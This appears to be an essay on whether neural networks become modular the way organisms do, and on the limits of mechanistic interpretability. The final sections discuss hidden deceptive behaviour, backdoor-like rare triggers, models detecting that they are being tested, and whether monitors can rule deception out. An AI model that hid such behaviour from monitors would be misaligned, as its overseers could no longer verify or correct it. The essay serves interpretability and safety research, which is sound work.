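Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains why AI systems are so opaque by repeating his colleague Chris Olah's remark that they are grown more than they are built. Neither evolution nor gradient descent takes a system's internal arrangement into account or prepares the system for tasks that have not yet come up. But the two processes differ in ways that affect whether the comparison holds.

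In the 2005 simulations, modular logic circuits outcompeted their rivals by adapting faster each time the goal changed. Gradient training normally adjusts a single network with no rivals, so the network gains nothing from being able to adapt quickly unless it also has a lower error or penalty now.

Gradient descent also changes every weight at each step, so a tangled network that needs small changes everywhere is at less of a disadvantage than a tangled circuit that needs several lucky mutations. In *Introduction*, the opening post of their series, the AI Safety Camp team guessed that near a solution, the time gradient descent needs grows with the number of weights D at a rate between √D and D. If so, confining a change to a module with a tenth of the weights would make adaptation about three to ten times as fast. But gradient descent has no obvious way of favouring networks with this advantage.

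The optimist's claim that organisms are modular is well supported for organs but less so for molecules. In *E. coli*'s metabolic network, for example, most textbook pathways span more than one module. The larger problem is that biologists still disagree about why organisms are modular, and whether the comparison extends to gradient training depends on the reason.

### Wentworth's reading and the search for theorems

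In *Evolution of Modularity*, John Wentworth explains modularity in organisms using Kashtan and Alon's work, which he sums up as "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment". Bacteria have to pursue different chemicals in different circumstances, with different demands on speed and energy, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. An animal that moves to a new place may need to eat different food while breathing the same air, which favours keeping the gut separate from the lungs. By contrast, a ribosome's task hardly ever changes, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Wentworth says he has seen only qualitative evidence that natural environments vary in the way this explanation requires.

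Extending this to neural networks requires that the world they learn about is itself modular, as Wentworth expects it to be. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, a few summary quantities carry most of the information that one part of the world contains about distant parts, much as one thermometer reading describes a room in Simon's building, and many different kinds of learner will end up using the same summaries.

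Wentworth wants to replace the analogy with proofs. What he calls a selection theorem shows what internal structure will emerge in some broad class of environments, whether through natural selection, machine learning or the market. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), he wrote that he knew of no general selection theorem for modularity. Kashtan and colleagues' matrix model comes close, but it covers only a single linear layer.

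He also gives an argument that would apply to both evolution and gradient descent. Both find a solution more easily if it is broad, meaning that small changes to it do little harm. He argues that a modular system should have broad solutions because many changes inside a module don't alter its effect on the rest of the system.

But his supporting calculation is wrong. Suppose that near the best solution, the error rises by x² + y² + 2cxy when two parameters change by x and y, where c is the strength of their interaction. Wentworth measures breadth by the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives, which here is 4(1 − c²). Interaction lowers the determinant, so he concludes that solutions are broadest when parameters interact little. But a lower determinant means a broader solution. The region where the error rises by less than 1 has an area of π/√(1 − c²), which is 3.1 when c is 0 and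 7.2 when c is 0.9. Interaction broadens the solution because a change in one parameter can make up for a change in the other.

The verbal argument doesn't depend on this calculation, but it is weak by itself, because any network with many more weights than it needs allows many harmless changes, whether or not it is modular.

### Which causes have a counterpart

| Cause in evolution | Nearest counterpart in training | Main difference |
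|---|---|---|
| Goals that recombine subtasks | Mixed training data | The goals arrive almost together |
| Cost of connections | Weight decay | It penalises strength, not number |
| Mutations that multiply | Products of weights in successive layers | Different paths share weights |
| Noise in cells | Dropout and random batches | Many large models train without dropout |
| Physical distance | None within a layer | Any neuron can reach any in the next layer |
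| Gene duplication | None | Training never copies a working part |

Changing goals have the closest counterpart in gradient training. A batch of text for a language model may contain French, Python and chess moves, which call for different skills in different combinations. In the matrix model, switching goals very fast has the same effect as averaging them, so mixed data could substitute for changing goals if one solution suits them all. Language models meet that condition better than the logic circuits did, because the text indicates which task to perform. In this respect they resemble the simulated gene networks that became modular when they had to produce several patterns of activity from different starting states.

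Most documents also appear only once or a few times in training, so a network should not specialise in one repeated switch between goals, as the AI Safety Camp team suspected their retina networks had. The team asked whether drawing examples at random already works like a series of varying goals. It might, but each step changes the weights too little for the network to adapt to one batch before the next arrives. Qian and colleagues trained a network under similar conditions on four unrelated functions, and it mixed them. Real data may be even less favourable to modularity, since Dorrell and colleagues showed that mixing variables can be the efficient solution when some combinations of values never occur, and no collection of text contains every combination.

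Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which in plain gradient descent is equivalent to penalizing squared weights. It is a poor substitute for a connection cost. With one goal, it made the two-by-two matrix tangled, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments it separated the rules less well than a penalty on the weights' absolute values.

Stacking layers can change what weight decay does. Suppose a signal passes through two weights, u and v, so that the path's strength is w = uv. For a given w, u² + v² is smallest when u and v are equal in size, where it equals 2|w|. A squared penalty on the weights therefore acts as an absolute-value penalty on the path. With three weights in a row, the smallest penalty is 3|w|^(2/3). The exponent is now below 1, and such exponents favoured the modular matrix in the two-by-two case.

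This works only if each path has its own weights, but paths through fully connected layers share weights. Suppose two fully connected layers must map (1, 1) to (1, 1). If both are identity matrices, their squared entries add up to 4. If every entry in both is 1/2, the total is 2, so the tangled solution still has the lower penalty.

Products of weights are also the closest equivalent in gradient training to mutations that multiply. If a path's strength is the product of two weights, u and v, the gradient for u is proportional to v, so when the two are equal, the path's strength changes at a rate proportional to itself. Suppose a task requires the strengths of two paths to add up to 1, and training starts them at 0.01 and 0.001 with no penalty. If each path is a single weight, gradient descent ends with both at about 0.5. With two equal weights in each path, the final strengths are 0.91 and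 0.09, and with three they are 0.996 and 0.004. Depth can therefore concentrate a task in a few strong paths, as multiplicative mutations did in Friedlander and colleagues' simulations.

Shared weights also limit this effect. So does Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, because it changes weights with small gradients by roughly as much as the others. Concentrating a task in a few paths produces modules only if the task divides into parts.

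Noise has several counterparts in gradient training. Constant noise did not separate the four functions of Qian and colleagues' network, but dropout did, and so did noise that grew with activity. DeepMind found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout. Rounding also produces noise that grows with a neuron's activity. In a common 16-bit number format, rounding errors can reach 0.4 per cent of the number, though they may well be too small to matter.

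Wentworth expects noise from finite samples to favour solutions that still work when the environment changes slightly. This is a reason to expect networks to generalise, but not to expect them to be modular unless the environment changes one part at a time.

Physical distance hardly constrains an ordinary neural network. A liver cell can't easily exchange signals with one particular cell in the foot, but a neuron in one layer can connect to any neuron in the next just as easily as to any other. The AI Safety Camp team wondered whether hardware might make distance matter again, since communication between chips takes time. Engineers do design expert models with this delay in mind, but they choose the boundaries between experts themselves, so these models are not evidence that training would find such boundaries.

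Gene duplication has no counterpart in gradient descent, which only adjusts the weights a network already has. This may be the most important difference, because duplication favours parts that still work in a new place. Charlie Steiner made a similar point in a comment on Wentworth's post, saying that a small mutation can give an animal a whole extra body segment, but that this is useful only if the segment has a simple interface with its neighbours. Training doesn't test whether parts work when copied. When Csordás and colleagues' network had to do two additions, it learned two separate adders from scratch. Engineers sometimes copy a trained layer several times to make experts and then train the copies further, which is much closer to gene duplication but isn't part of ordinary training.

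Training does contain something that favours separate modules. But we can't point to a cause that operates in ordinary training as it did in the simulations, and two of the causes proposed for modularity in evolution are almost entirely missing.

### Can anyone explain a complex system from its parts?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the search for such explanations is misguided. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, they describe neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak non-linear connections. They argue that researchers should begin with high-level properties, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following molecules and psychologists explain a decision without adding up the contributions of neurons. They favour representation engineering, which studies and alters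 patterns of activity across many neurons.

They also argue that no explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture what a leading model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph were enough, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. An explanation that keeps only the main patterns will leave out rare cases, where they expect many of the dangers to be.

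They describe a poor track record. One method for highlighting the parts of a picture that influenced a network gave nearly the same results after researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different kinds when researchers used another collection of text. DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one skill in its model Chinchilla, but those components worked less well when the question format changed slightly.

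The essay appeared in May 2025, before the neuron studies of 2026, so its claim that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent" is out of date. Its point about length is still important, but it applies to explanations that someone has to grasp all at once. A thousand-page aircraft manual is useful to a mechanic who needs only the chapter on the brakes. An explanation of a network could likewise be as long as the weights, provided that it is modular, meaning that readers can consult one part without knowing the rest. AI agents can also now write and test descriptions of neurons, so human labour limits the length of an explanation less than it did.

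The weather is a doubtful example for their case as well. Forecasters ignore molecules because temperature and pressure summarise them well, the kind of aggregate description that Simon thought near-decomposable systems allow. Dmitry Vaintrob points out in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* that an engineer can analyse the beams of a bridge without tracking the crystals in the steel, since the crystals affect the beams only through a few quantities such as strain. He suggests that trained networks may have similar levels, with simple copying circuits at the bottom and grammar or chess positions higher up. He offers this as a plausible story and doesn't put its probability above 50 per cent.

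Other defenders make stronger claims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, disputes the view that faithful explanations must become useless as models grow more complex. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, are more cautious. They note that neurons and attention heads often fail to match functional roles, and they treat how to divide a network into parts as an open question. On their view, failing to explain a network in terms of its neurons would not show that it has no explainable parts.

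Leo Gao, whose team trained the sparse language models, defends the goal of understanding networks completely in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares such understanding to using a proper debugger, which often reveals that a programmer had unknowingly made several wrong assumptions. He thinks the field can track its progress by replacing a model's activity with activity simulated from an explanation, or by removing everything outside a proposed circuit, and then measuring how much performance drops. He concedes that on the strictest measures devised by late 2025, every existing method scored exactly zero.

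Wentworth has a different complaint about current methods: researchers have to start again with each new type of network. In *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?*, he proposes using selection theorems in both directions. Researchers would find a structure in one network, work out which feature of the environment produced it, and then predict where that feature would produce structure in another network. Wentworth agreed with a reader's objection that this requires a way to describe the structure of the environment, and the theorems themselves are also still missing.

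### How much modularity is enough

Whether a network is modular enough depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation. Explaining one behaviour requires the least modularity. A small set of parts has to produce the behaviour, and the rest of the network can be a tangle as long as it doesn't interfere on the inputs in question. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing quotation marks meets this standard. But even if researchers could explain every behaviour this way, the explanations may not combine into an explanation of the whole model. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether all possible data could be divided into small regions, each with its own explanation, without there being any explanation for the whole.

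To predict the effect of an edit, a researcher also has to know what else the edited part influences. The links out of its module must be few or weak on all the inputs the model will receive. Even weak links can matter over time. If an edit has an unexpected effect on one word in 1,000, a 1,000-word answer has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such effect. Weak links between the parts of Simon's near-decomposable systems also matter over long periods.

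The AI Safety Camp team imagined an ambitious edit of this kind, in which researchers would find the module that holds an AI system's goals while the system is still weak, freeze it, and let the rest of the network keep learning. The team doubted this would work, because the other weights could learn to bypass the frozen module, just as later layers make up for an ablated layer. But researchers can at least test an edit by comparing the model's behaviour before and after it.

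Ruling out a hidden behaviour is much harder because there may be nothing to compare. Finding one circuit for deception shows that a model can deceive, but showing that it has no such circuit requires understanding every part and every interaction that could matter, including on inputs that nobody has tried. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind asks how much of a model one would have to understand to be sure, and whether 99.99 per cent would be enough. In the Gemma 3 model with 286,000 important neurons for each token, understanding 99.9 per cent of them would leave 286 unexplained, far more than the two neurons that the quotation-mark circuit needed along with an attention head.

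A commenter on Nanda's post proposed getting round this by running only the 99.9 per cent that researchers understand. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a model that they cover. Nanda added that a reconstruction can carry over behaviour that nobody has understood, for example in the exact values of the activations. He also worried about what might emerge when a great many individually sensible rules act together.

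Bushnaq pointed out that average performance is little help in finding what is missing. Suppose a hidden behaviour affects one token in a million, and leaving it out makes the error on that token ten times the average. The model's loss would then rise by less than 0.001 per cent. Tigges and colleagues accepted a rise about 3,000 times as large when they decided which neurons to keep.

Average measures of modularity are also misleading, because a network could score very well on Q and n-cut and still have a weak link carrying a single bit from a module that recognises a rare trigger to one that acts on it. To rule out this behaviour, researchers would need a limit on what every link can carry, rather than a low average. Modules would still make the search easier, because a narrow interface has fewer possible messages to check. But a commenter on Gao's essay argued that answering even one question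 about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model would make the answer wrong.

Vaintrob accepts that a network could hide deception so well that no method would find it. He thinks trained networks are unlikely to be like this, and compares them to ordinary software, which programmers can sometimes prove correct even though no method works for every possible program. He also suggests that deception is a high-level behaviour. If only a few such behaviours are active for each token, a monitor could check them all with little computation. This depends on his proposed separation between levels, which would have to hold in rare cases as well as typical ones.

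Nanda concluded that, barring a breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will be highly reliable against a system far more capable than people, and that developers should combine several imperfect methods. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how his team then gave up on complete reverse-engineering in favour of methods they could test on specific tasks. In one example, from Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet detected that it was being tested, adding a chosen direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex techniques.
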